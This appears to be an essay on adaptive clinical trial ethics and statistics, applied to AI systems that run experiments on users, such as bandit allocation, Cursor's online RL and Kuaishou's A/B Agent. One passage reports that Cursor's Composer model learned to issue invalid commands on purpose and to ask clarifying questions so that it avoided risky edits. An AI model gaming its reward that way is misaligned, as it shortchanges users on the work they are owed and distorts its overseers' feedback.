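# What the ethics of adaptive clinical trials implies for AI systems that experiment on people

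## Adaptive trials and AI systems that experiment on users

An adaptive clinical trial is a medical experiment that changes part of its own design in response to results as they come in, following rules the investigators wrote beforehand. For example, it may drop a drug that is doing badly, or give a drug that is doing well to a larger share of future patients. Doctors, statisticians and ethicists have argued over such trials for decades, and much of the argument concerns what investigators owe to participants.

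A similar process now runs on shopping apps, video feeds, chatbots and programming tools. An AI system chooses something to try on the people who use the product, measures how they respond and uses those responses to choose what later users get. A system that does this is an *experimenting AI system*.

### How a trial works and how it adapts

A clinical trial compares treatments by giving them to people and recording what happens. Each treatment is called an *arm*, so a new drug might be one arm and the standard drug another. In a randomised trial, investigators assign people to arms at random so that, apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in their treatment. Under *equal randomisation*, each person is equally likely to be assigned to any arm, and the probabilities stay fixed throughout the trial. Investigators choose the main outcome in advance, such as survival after ninety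 days, and calculate how many patients they need to detect a difference large enough to matter.

Patients usually join a trial over months or years, so the first results come in long before the last patient enrols. An *interim analysis* is a look at the data collected so far. Often only an independent data monitoring committee sees the analysis.

People disagree about which changes after such a look make a trial "adaptive". At an April 2025 workshop in Cambridge, attended by 113 statisticians, ethicists, trialists, regulators and patient representatives, some counted any mid-course change while others meant a single technique. *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin et al., 2026), the article that came out of the workshop, defines an adaptive design element as a change to some aspect of the trial that the investigators specified in advance, that the trial's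 own data trigger, and that comes with a matching statistical analysis, also specified in advance. A trial with at least one such element is adaptive. In a fixed design, the investigators settle everything at the start, and the analysis assumes that nothing changed.

Ad hoc alterations, which investigators think up partway through a trial, fall outside both categories. Baas and colleagues do not regard them as design, because nobody could examine their safeguards before the study began. Regulators draw the same line. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug development, uses the phrase "prospectively planned modifications" in its 2025 draft, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*.

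The main kinds of adaptation, with trials that Baas and colleagues give as examples, are these:

- *Sample size re-estimation*: statisticians use the data so far to correct the number of patients the trial needs, as in NOTACS, a trial of breathing support after heart surgery.
- *Group sequential design*: the investigators analyse the data at planned points and stop early if the answer is already clear or the treatment has little hope of working, as in PROTECTION, a trial on kidney injury.
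- *Adding, dropping or selecting arms*: treatments enter or leave while the trial carries on, as in RECOVERY, which tested many treatments for COVID-19.
- *Adaptive enrichment*: the trial narrows its enrolment to the kind of patient who seems to benefit, an option built into the cancer trial TAPPAS.
- *Response-adaptive randomisation*: the chance of getting each arm shifts with the results so far, often towards the arm doing better, as in endTB, a tuberculosis trial.

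The case for adapting a trial is easiest to see with sample size. Suppose the investigators expect patients' outcomes to vary little, and so enrol fewer patients, but the outcomes vary a lot. A fixed trial will end too small to tell the treatments apart, and its patients will have taken on risk and inconvenience without the question being answered. If the investigators instead plan to re-estimate the sample size during the trial, they can find the error in time to enrol more patients. This makes the trial more complex, and can bias it if the people running it learn the interim results.

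Response-adaptive randomisation is the most contentious item on the list and the closest to what software companies do. Some of the remaining stigma around the word "adaptive" dates from the method's use in a 1980s trial of ECMO, a heart-lung machine for newborns in respiratory failure.

All of these designs need the outcome that drives the adaptation to arrive soon enough to change what happens to later patients. This can be a serious obstacle for a cancer drug, but it is hardly one for a website, where the outcome is a click.

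### A/B tests

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns some of its live users to different versions of a product and compares what the groups do. Besides the main measure, such as sales, engineers usually watch *guardrail metrics*, which the new version must not worsen.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment Meta ran on users of its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded replies likely to earn a heart emoji from the user. They randomly assigned users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts in each arm. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with a heavy weight received 28% more. The heavier weight also somewhat lowered offline helpfulness scores, and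 rewarding hearts too strongly produced a model that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

In clinical trial terms, this is a three-arm randomised comparison. People did all the work, from building the variants and running the test to reading the result and choosing what to do next. AI systems that experiment on users take over some of that work. The ethics depend a good deal on which part they take over, and the systems fall into three broad kinds.

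### Allocation algorithms

The simplest kind of system keeps the variants fixed and changes the share of users who see each one. People might write five versions of a page, and an algorithm then sends more visitors to the versions that are getting a better response. It has to divide visitors between *exploration*, assigning people to a variant in order to learn about it, and *exploitation*, assigning them to the variant that looks best now. Computer scientists call the standard methods bandit algorithms, after the original puzzle about choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

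This is response-adaptive randomisation under another name. If the operator also fixes the rule and the analysis in advance, the test closely fits the definition of an adaptive trial. Every version a visitor might see existed before the test began, so someone could have looked at it beforehand.

### Models retrained on what users do

In the second kind, the company puts a model in front of users, trains it on their responses and puts the new version in front of users again, so there is no fixed set of options.

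Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, does this with the suggested searches on its homepage, which appear before the user has typed anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes these suggestions from a shopper's profile and recent behaviour. Every day, a second model that predicts clicks is trained on the latest interaction logs. The language model is then updated by reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever outputs earn a high reward), with the predicted chance of a click as a main part of the reward. Shoppers' responses to the new suggestions feed the following day's update. In a ten-day A/B test, the version with daily updates consistently drew a higher click-through rate. Clicks affect the language model only through the click-prediction model, but a shopper who ignores a suggestion today still slightly influences what other shoppers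 see tomorrow.

The code editor Cursor runs a faster loop. Its Tab feature guesses a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified case. Suppose a suggestion should appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

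0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The training method lets the model vary its behaviour at random, observes which actions score well and reinforces those. So the random draw of a trial is still there, but it has moved inside the model. No one assigns a programmer to an arm. Each programmer gets a sample of whatever the model is currently inclined to do.

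The method also needs data from the current version of the model, so every training step requires a new release to users. Cursor's engineers shortened that cycle to 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into reward signals, updates the model's weights, runs automated tests to catch regressions, and releases the updated model. In an A/B test, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

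The loop also went wrong in two ways. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model was never penalized for them and learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. At another point, the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Until then, programmers using the model for real work were presumably getting one that avoided some of that work.

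Chatbots are a slower and more ambiguous case. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the model behind its social AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each new version drew on conversations with real users, and a seven-day A/B test measured its effect on engagement. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement, the best by 19.4% on a measure of depth. But trained annotators, not users, supplied the main reward signal, and staff chose which version to release. This is probably better described as Meta experimenting with a model than as a model experimenting on people.

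None of this is yet the normal way to run a language model. In March 2026, Dong, Ye and colleagues still described the dominant practice as training offline and then deploying a static model (*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*). They want to change that, though they tried their method only on text-based games.

### Agents that invent what to try

The third kind of system writes the options it tests, whereas a bandit algorithm searches among options that someone has given it. The clearest example comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also sells goods through its app. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a system on a large language model to do work that the company's engineers used to do by hand. The system proposes a change to the recommendation strategy, which is a rule, with its numerical settings, for what the app shows to whom. It then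 tests the change on users, analyzes the results and tries again.

The system breaks the records of the company's old experiments into small entries and files them in a tree by business area, scenario, stage of the recommendation process and objective. Each entry gives the idea behind a change, its settings, the conditions it suited, the result and the risks. When a request comes in, such as to raise sales in the short-video feed, the system retrieves past entries that match its wording or meaning, favours those nearby in the tree, and drafts a new strategy with concrete settings, supporting evidence and a risk assessment. Five AI judges score the draft for correctness, evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty, and the system revises it.

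Before launch, the strategy passes an automatic rule check and a review by both AI agents and people. The human reviewers look for risks to the system and can stop a strategy that might break something. They do not edit what the agent wrote or make "benefit judgments", so they do not assess whether a strategy is good for the company or for the people who will see it.

The strategy then runs on 10% of real traffic, against a control group of the same size. The system compares the new test with the one it was derived from, to see what the latest change did, and with other tests derived from that same one, to see which settings worked best. If this line of tests looks promising, the system adjusts the settings and tests again. If gains have levelled off or a guardrail metric has worsened, it takes a different idea from the tree. It adds both successes and failures to its records. The loop ends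 when improvement stops, the budget for experiments runs out or the guardrails rule out further exploration.

Jiang and colleagues report results from five rounds alongside the best result human experts achieved on the same problem. The main measure was the value of goods sold, and the four guardrails were watch time, live-stream sales, total platform sales and total platform orders.

| Strategy | Tuning time | Change in sales value (confidence interval) | Guardrails that fell |
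|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.123% (−3.38 to 5.62) | 3 of 4 |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.566% (0.20 to 4.93) | 4 of 4 |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.902% (0.38 to 5.43) | 1 of 4 |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.253% (1.41 to 5.10) | none |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.829% (2.38 to 7.27) | none |
| Human experts | 14 days | +2.679% (−0.22 to 5.58) | 2 of 4 |

The main result is the 4.829% gain in round five, reached in eight days, while the experts took fourteen. The gain over the control group is solid, but the lead over the experts is less certain because the two intervals overlap. The guardrail results are even less certain, because all of their intervals include zero. Tests of a day or two could not show whether the early rounds caused harm or confirm that the last round was harmless.

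Other companies have built similar agents that involve people at different stages. YouTube's system, described in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses one agent to write changes to the ranking model and another to pick the best candidates each day, assign them live traffic and end tests that look unpromising. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The system runs on the order of a hundred experiments a week, compared with at most ten when engineers worked by hand. In the more cautious *AutoLR* (2026) pipeline, an engineer reviews each candidate before the live test, and there is a second review before full rollout.

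Most experiments run by a second Kuaishou system did not qualify for full rollout. *AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026) reports that the system's agents produced 374 ideas in three weeks, of which 106 passed a review gate and 100 went live. Only 10 qualified for full rollout, so users were also exposed to 90 that did not.

Retrained models stretch the term "adaptive trial" as Baas and colleagues use it. A patient who joins a drug trial in its tenth month gets the same drug as one who joined in the first, but a programmer who opens Cursor in the afternoon may get a different model from the one in use that morning. A/B Agent stretches the term further. Its underlying model, prompts and tuning rules stay fixed throughout, so its procedure is written down in advance, but the strategy that users met in round four did not exist until round three was over. Baas and colleagues want trials planned ahead so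 that outsiders can examine the safeguards before anyone enrols. With A/B Agent, outsiders could examine the procedure beforehand but not the treatments it would go on to produce.

The stakes are usually lower than in medicine. A bad search suggestion does less harm than a bad tuberculosis regimen, and most of the systems above are trying to sell things or hold attention. But the stakes may rise. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned in 2016 that autonomous experimentation bears on transport and healthcare, where large populations cannot easily do without the service, and that its particular risks had received too little attention. Medicine has spent half a century working out what an investigator owes to a person whose treatment is also an experiment. Which of those duties do the operators of these systems owe to their users?

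## How adaptive allocation works and what it does for the people in it

Anyone comparing two treatments has to choose between exploration and exploitation each time a new patient arrives. A clinic that always picks the current leader may abandon a good treatment because the first two patients who received it did badly, and it won't discover the mistake because no later patient gets that treatment. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, call such rules "sticky" because they can settle permanently on the worse treatment. A clinic that keeps randomising equally will probably find out which treatment is better, but half its patients get the worse one, including those who arrive after the evidence has begun to favour the other.

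Response-adaptive randomisation is a compromise, because patients still have some chance of being assigned to the treatment that is doing worse. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician whose 1971 dissertation dealt with bandit problems recalls thinking it unethical to keep randomising patients to therapies that were doing poorly, and being surprised that trialists did so. How much patients gain from adaptive allocation depends on the allocation rule, the size of the trial and the true difference in effectiveness between the treatments.

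### Thompson sampling step by step

The oldest adaptive rule, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, gives each patient a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the very wide use of this rule in machine learning with the rarity of adaptive allocation in medicine.

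Take two arms, A and B, and an outcome that is either a success or a failure, such as a recovery or a click. Each arm has a true success rate that nobody knows. The rule then runs as a loop:

1. Before any results come in, treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it Beta(1, 1).
2. After each result, update the arm that produced it. A success adds 1 to the first number and a failure adds 1 to the second. The resulting curve, called the posterior, describes how plausible each rate now is.
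3. Work out the probability that A's rate is higher than B's.
4. Give the next person A with that probability, and B otherwise. Then return to step 2.

Suppose that eight people have taken part. A had 3 successes in 4 and B had 1 in 4, so the posteriors are Beta(4, 2) and Beta(2, 4). To find the probability that A is better, take each possible rate *x* for A, weight it by its plausibility, multiply by the probability that B's rate lies below *x*, and add up:

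P(A better) = ∫₀¹ 20*x*³(1 − *x*) · [1 − (1 − *x*)⁵ − 5*x*(1 − *x*)⁴] d*x* = 1 − 1/42 − 5/63 = 113/126 ≈ 0.90.

The ninth person therefore gets A with a probability of about 0.90. Software can skip the integral by drawing one random number from each posterior and assigning the arm with the higher draw, which gives A the same probability. If the ninth person gets A, the tenth person's probability of getting A rises to 0.93 if the ninth does well and falls to 0.82 if the ninth does badly.

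This is a big shift on thin evidence. If the arms were identical and four of the eight people recovered, chance alone would give A at least three of the four recoveries 24% of the time. Few doctors would change their practice on that, yet the odds already stand at nearly nine to one. (Whether anyone may still give the tenth person B is a question about equipoise, which has a section of its own.)

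Statisticians who like this method but think it shifts too quickly often temper it by raising the two probabilities to some power *c* and rescaling them to add up to one. With *c* = 1/2, the ninth person gets A with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.90. Another version increases *c* from zero to 1/2 over the course of the trial. In a trial planned for 200 people, the ninth person would then get A with a probability of only 0.51.

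### What the participants gain

Robertson and colleagues simulated each of several rules 10,000 times, with true success rates of 25% on one arm and 35% on the other. They called an imbalance marked when the worse arm got more people than the better one by over 10% of the sample, or more than 20 people in a trial of 200.

| Rule | Successes among 200 | Marked imbalance towards worse arm | Successes among 654 | Marked imbalance towards worse arm |
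|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Tempered Thompson (growing *c*) | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Everyone on the better arm | 70 | none | 229 | none |

On average, Thompson sampling achieves half of the possible gain over equal randomisation in the smaller trial and nearly three quarters in the larger one. In the smaller trial, it is also about twice as likely as equal randomisation to produce a marked imbalance towards the worse treatment. Equal randomisation here means a separate coin toss for each person. Investigators can reduce the chance of such an imbalance under equal randomisation to zero by randomising in balanced blocks.

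The bad cases are much worse with Thompson sampling than with coin tosses, which the percentages don't show. An unlucky run of coin tosses might put 114 of 200 people on the worse arm. In the worst 2.5% of simulated trials with Thompson sampling, at least 191 of the 200 were put there. If a few early patients on the better arm do badly, the rule sends hardly anyone else to it, so there are few later results to correct the early impression. When the worse arm's success rate is ten points lower, putting 191 people on it instead of 100 means about nine fewer successes.

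In the rule's defence, Robertson and colleagues point out that wrong-way imbalance is most likely when the arms differ little, which is also when it does the least harm. It becomes rare when the difference is larger. Once the better arm's success rate passed about 40%, simple coin tossing was more likely to produce a marked wrong-way imbalance than any of the adaptive rules they plotted. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reports a similar pattern when the success rates are 20 points apart.

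Investigators can also restrain the rule, but this reduces its benefits. Thall and colleagues began with a *burn-in*, a stretch of equal randomisation, for the first 20 patients. This cut the chance of a marked imbalance from about 14% to 8.4%, but also reduced the average advantage to the better arm. Keeping the probabilities between 10% and 90% and tempering them, as in the *Stabilizing* simulations, reduces wrong-way imbalance and false positives. It also lowers the success rate somewhat, though in most cases the rate stays above that of equal randomisation.

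### Why some rules need more people

A trial with equal randomisation needs 654 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 35%. Statisticians call this chance the trial's *power*. Many adaptive rules have less power with the same number of people because they make the groups unequal, and the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. If outcomes vary equally on both arms, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>, where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes. This sum is 0.020 for two groups of 100 and about 0.056 for groups of 180 and 20, nearly three times as much.

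How much power an adaptive rule loses depends on how strongly it favours the arm that is ahead. In *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, Smith and Villar (2018) simulated a two-arm trial with 116 people. Equal randomisation had 90% power. Thompson sampling put 73% of people on the better arm and had 87% power. More aggressive rules put between 76% and 89% of people on that arm, and their power ranged from 78% down to 17%.

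A company that only wants extra clicks can accept low power, since it doesn't need to establish how much better one page is than another. Low power is a bigger problem if the company also relies on guardrail metrics. The algorithm assigns people according to the main measure and leaves few on the losing version, so there is less data for comparing the versions on anything else, including harm.

In medicine, investigators usually have to restore the lost power by recruiting more patients, which can cancel the benefit. Korn and Freidlin argued this in a 2011 paper that set off a long dispute. Yuan and Yin (2011), in *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, quote one of its comparisons, between treatments with success rates of 20% and 40%. The adaptive designs produced an average of 93.5 or 92.9 failures, slightly more than the 92.4 under equal randomisation. Proschan and Evans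 (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, cite the same paper for the stronger claim that the enlarged trial gives the inferior treatment to more patients. The quoted figures do not establish this, because a larger trial can have more failures even when fewer of its patients receive the worse treatment.

### Rules that protect power

Korn and Freidlin simulated only the tempered form of Thompson sampling. Defenders of adaptive allocation reply that other rules are designed to split patients in the way that best serves an explicit goal.

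If the goal is maximum power, the best split is the *Neyman allocation*. Arm A's share is

√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) ÷ [√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) + √(*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>))],

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the success rates. More people go to the arm with the more variable outcomes, and a yes/no outcome varies most when its rate is near 50%. An equal split is therefore not the most powerful one in general, although many papers say that it is.

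When the two treatments' success rates add up to more than 1, Neyman allocation gives the worse treatment to more patients, because that treatment's results vary more. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B succeeds 60% of the time, then 62% of patients get B.

Other investigators fix the power and minimise the expected number of failures instead. The best split then gives A a share of √*p*<sub>A</sub> ÷ (√*p*<sub>A</sub> + √*p*<sub>B</sub>), which always favours the better arm. The two allocations can be set against an equal split by working out how many people each would need to match the precision of an equally randomised trial of 1,000, with the same rates of 90% and 60%:

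| Allocation | People needed | People on the worse arm | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Neyman (most power) | 945 | 586 | 270 |
| Failure-minimising | 1,057 | 475 | 248 |

The most efficient design needs 55 fewer participants but causes 20 more failures, while the design most protective of participants needs 57 more people and prevents two failures. The choice between them depends partly on the horizon, meaning everyone whose treatment the result will affect.

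Small savings like that last one are typical. Yuan and Yin derived an upper limit on how many failures any adaptive rule can prevent in a two-arm trial with yes/no outcomes if it must match the error rates of equal randomisation. When the better treatment's success rate is up to 50% higher than the other's, the best possible rule typically prevents less than 1% of failures. Even when the success rate is twice as high, the rule often prevents less than 3%.

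Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, are more optimistic. Most of the piece is a reply to Korn and Freidlin that Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu wrote in 2011 and that missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters. They simulated each rule at different sample sizes until it reached 80% power, and only then counted failures. Two of their three cases, with the numbers on the worse arm worked out from the proportions they give, are these:

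| Success rates | Rule | People needed | People on the worse arm | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 35% | Equal | 219 | 110 | 159 |
| 20% and 35% | Tempered Thompson | 218 | 69 | 152 |
| 20% and 35% | Failure-minimising | 210 | 90 | 150 |
| 30% and 60% | Equal | 68 | 34 | 37.4 |
| 30% and 60% | Tempered Thompson | 70 | 22 | 34.6 |
| 30% and 60% | Failure-minimising | 66 | 27 | 34.5 |

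Here both adaptive rules put fewer people on the worse arm at equal power, so Proschan and Evans's claim cannot hold in general. But the savings look too large. For rates of 20% and 35%, Yuan and Yin's formula limits the saving to about 2% of failures, yet Zhu and colleagues report nearly 6% with the allocation that is optimal under that formula. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so some gap is possible in trials this small. The choice of test may also explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues used the standard statistical test, which can produce too many false positives after some kinds of adaptive allocation, and they gave no false-positive rates. The safest reading is that a well-chosen rule can spare only a few patients in a two-arm trial without losing power.

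The large gains in Robertson and colleagues' simulations came from comparing allocation rules at the same trial size, without requiring equally reliable results. That comparison may be right for a website, where the operator often cares mostly about how visitors fare during the test, but it is wrong for a trial whose result will guide other doctors.

### When outcomes drift

Adaptive allocation also makes a comparison vulnerable to anything that changes over time. Suppose two treatments are identical. The first 100 patients split evenly, and about 30% recover on each arm, but A has a tiny lead and the rule gives A to 90 of the next 100. Those later patients happen to be healthier, and half of them recover. A now has about 60 recoveries among 140 people, or 43%, while B has about 20 among 60, or 33%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from when people joined. Equal randomisation avoids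 this because both arms take in the same mix of early and late patients.

Thall and colleagues simulated a trial of up to 200 people in which everyone's chance of success rose by 20 percentage points from start to finish. With Thompson sampling, this drift raised the false-positive rate from 18% to 36%. The rate without drift was already high, partly because their design checked for a winner continuously.

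When success rates rise during a trial, some allocation rules produce more false positives than others. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated trials of 100 people in which success rates climbed by up to 24 points. The false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% under a rule built to treat as many participants as possible with the better arm, but stayed close to 5% under the failure-minimising rule. In trials with several arms, guaranteeing the control arm its usual share of patients gave similar protection.

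Statisticians can correct the analysis afterwards, but the correction loses information. One method is to estimate the difference between treatments within each period and average the results. Proschan and Evans work through a case where 10 patients split nine to one in favour of the new treatment and the next 10 split one to nine. With this method, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many patients to be as precise as one with equal randomisation.

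Another option is a *randomisation test*, in which statisticians hold the observed outcomes fixed, rerun the allocation rule many times, and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. Villar and colleagues found that this kept false positives at 5% whatever the drift, but it reduced power. In a simulated trial of 150 people with success rates of 30% and 70%, adaptive allocation had about 81% power with the ordinary test and 61% with the randomisation test, while equal randomisation had 99%. However, about 22 more of the 150 people had a successful outcome under adaptive allocation than under equal randomisation. That trade-off might be worthwhile for 150 patients with a grave and very rare disease.

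Drift is normal for an online product. Visitors on a weekday morning differ from those on the day before a holiday, and in A/B Agent's short tests the time of the week could plausibly affect sales more than the strategy did. Its equal-sized control groups guarded against this. That protection is lost when an allocation algorithm lets a version's share of traffic shrink to almost nothing.

### Biased estimates and bad data

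A rule that starves the losing arm also distorts the estimate of how bad that arm is. If an arm starts with a lucky streak, the rule sends it more people and the estimate corrects itself. After an unlucky streak the arm gets few people, and the low estimate stands. Robertson and colleagues give the size of the bias for a trial without early stopping as

bias = −Cov(*N*, *p̂*) ÷ E(*N*),

where *N* is the number of people the arm ends up with, *p̂* is its observed success rate and E(*N*) is the average of *N* over many repetitions. When better results bring more people, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low on average. The bias shrinks as the arm gets more people, and for mild rules it tends to be small.

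Researchers have evaluated bias less often than power. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies of inference after adaptive allocation. Of the 32 studies for which power was relevant, 26 evaluated it numerically, compared with 8 of the 35 for which bias was relevant.

In hospital trials, staff who see eight patients in a row get the same treatment can guess which arm is doing better, and they may hold back a sick patient, or put one forward, based on that guess. This problem mostly does not carry over to software, because engineers do not decide which visitor opens an app next.

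A data-entry error in a fixed trial spoils some of the analysis, but in an adaptive trial it can also change patients' chances of receiving each treatment. Thall and colleagues describe a chemotherapy trial in sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue and bone, in which the allocation odds depended on two facts about each patient. Staff entered the wrong values for many patients, which substantially changed the odds in two of the four patient groups. The odds still favoured the better treatment, but only because that treatment turned out to be better in all four groups.

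### The ECMO trials

One very small trial had most of these difficulties. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan wanted to test ECMO, a heart-lung machine, on newborns whose lungs were failing. They expected about 80% of such babies to die on conventional treatment, and they did not want to give half the babies in the trial a treatment they thought was much worse than ECMO.

The Michigan doctors used a randomised version of *play-the-winner*. The original rule involves no chance, and the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. The randomised version works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and a random draw decided each baby's treatment. If a baby survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, an ECMO ball went in. If a baby died on ECMO or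 survived on conventional treatment, a conventional ball went in.

The first baby drew ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which raised the ratio to three to one. The next ten all drew ECMO and survived. When randomisation stopped, 11 babies had received ECMO and lived, and one had received conventional treatment and died. Proschan and Evans point out that this baby was also sicker than the others and might have died on either treatment.

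Statisticians could not agree on how strong this evidence was. If ECMO made no difference, the second baby would have died and the others would have lived whatever treatment they received. In that case, the chance that the urn would assign all 11 survivors to ECMO is 2/39, or 0.051, which is close to the conventional threshold for significance. But most standard tests treat the size of each group as fixed. They give the probability that, if exactly one baby gets conventional treatment, it is the one who died. With this urn that probability is 0.62, which is no evidence that ECMO helped. It is so high because a death on conventional treatment makes the urn more likely to assign later babies to ECMO, so when only one baby gets conventional treatment, it is usually the one who died. Proschan and Evans report both figures from L. J. Wei's 1988 analysis and argue that the group sizes should count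 as evidence, since so many babies got ECMO because babies on ECMO were doing well.

Someone who trusted the expected death rate of 80% hardly needed either calculation, because at that rate the chance of 11 survivals in a row is about one in 49 million. But investigators randomise because such expectations can be wrong, and this one may have been. In a second trial, in Boston, 6 of the 10 babies on conventional treatment survived, as did 28 of the 29 on ECMO, according to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, a review of the field. The death rate on conventional treatment was therefore 40%, although the Boston babies may have differed from those in Michigan.

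Sources disagree about the Boston trial's design. Robertson and colleagues say it used fixed randomisation, while *Pediatric ECMO Research* classes it as adaptive. A split of 10 to 29 would be very unusual if the odds had stayed even throughout.

A much larger British trial in the 1990s compared conventional care with referral to one of five ECMO centres and confirmed the Michigan conclusion. The ECMO review also cites a pooled analysis of four trials, in which 77% of babies given ECMO survived to leave hospital, compared with 44% of those given conventional care.

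The Michigan doctors were right about ECMO, and their design gave only one baby conventional treatment, where an equal split would have given it to six. But the trial failed to convince enough of their colleagues. Before the question was settled, four babies died on conventional treatment in Boston, and more babies had to go without ECMO in Britain. We cannot know how many of those deaths a larger control group in Michigan would have prevented, or whether any trial of 12 babies could have settled the question.

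### What later trials did differently

Adaptive allocation nearly disappeared from medicine after that. For *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (2025), Wilson, Julious and colleagues searched for trials that had planned to use it. They found 65 up to October 2023 but none between the ECMO trial and 2003, although Robertson and colleagues mention one from that period, of the antidepressant fluoxetine. Investigators had learned to build in safeguards, and 88% of the 65 trials had a burn-in while 51% restricted how far the odds could move.

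Among the trials with results, Wilson and colleagues found none that had given too many people an ineffective treatment, and the trials used 22% fewer patients on average than planned. These findings are encouraging but do not settle the dispute, because over half of the trials with results reported the changes in allocation inadequately, and 85% of the 65 trials had planned other adaptations, such as stopping early, which could account for much of the reduction in patients.

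The case for adaptive allocation is stronger when a trial compares more than two treatments, because there are more bad options to move people away from. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide from 2025, suggests fixed or tightly restricted allocation for two arms. For trials with several treatments and a shared control, it suggests giving the control a fixed and relatively high share of participants and adapting the shares given to the treatments. Villar and colleagues simulated a rule of this general kind with three arms and 100 people. It had about the same power as equal randomisation and produced 13% to 16% more successes.

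*Adaptive designs in clinical trials* describes a real trial along these lines, which compared three drug combinations for elderly patients with a dangerous form of leukaemia. Each patient had a one-third chance of getting the standard combination for as long as all three arms were open. After 24 patients, the chance of being assigned to one of the experimental combinations had fallen to about 7%, and the investigators dropped that combination. They ended the trial after 34 patients. Very few people received a treatment that was doing badly, though 24 patients across three arms is little evidence for dropping one.

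Allocation algorithms on websites have some advantages over all of these trials. They often have many versions to choose from, outcomes that arrive in seconds and far more than 654 visitors, so a short unlucky streak is less likely to skew allocation for long. An operator can also use a long burn-in and a permanent minimum share for every version, which would remove much of the benefit in a small trial.

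## Who bears the cost of learning and who gets the benefit

Whatever rule assigns participants to arms, some get the worse arm so that others can learn which arm is worse. Most of the people who benefit usually come later.

The French statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz named two standards for judging this exchange. *Collective ethics* requires a design to maximise the total benefit to the group, while *individual ethics* requires it to maximise the benefit to each individual subject when they need treatment. Some later writers extend "individual" to everyone in the trial, as opposed to future patients. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, objects that this only contrasts a small group with a large one.

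### Whose benefit adaptive allocation serves

Sim disagrees with the advocates who often present adaptive allocation as a victory for individual ethics because it moves patients away from the treatment that is doing worse. Investigators who shift the odds because they now believe A is better still give B to some patients while believing it is worse. They can answer that most patients now get A, but that describes the group as a whole and doesn't help the patient who draws B. The statistician Richard Royall had already drawn the stricter conclusion that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the chance of B should give the next patient A.

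Sim asks a similar question about whether patients already taking B should be switched. Evidence strong enough to lower the next patient's odds of getting B seems strong enough to justify switching current patients too, where medically possible, but switching them would ruin the comparison. A website operator can switch users in seconds, so one who leaves them on the worse-performing version can't say that moving them is impractical.

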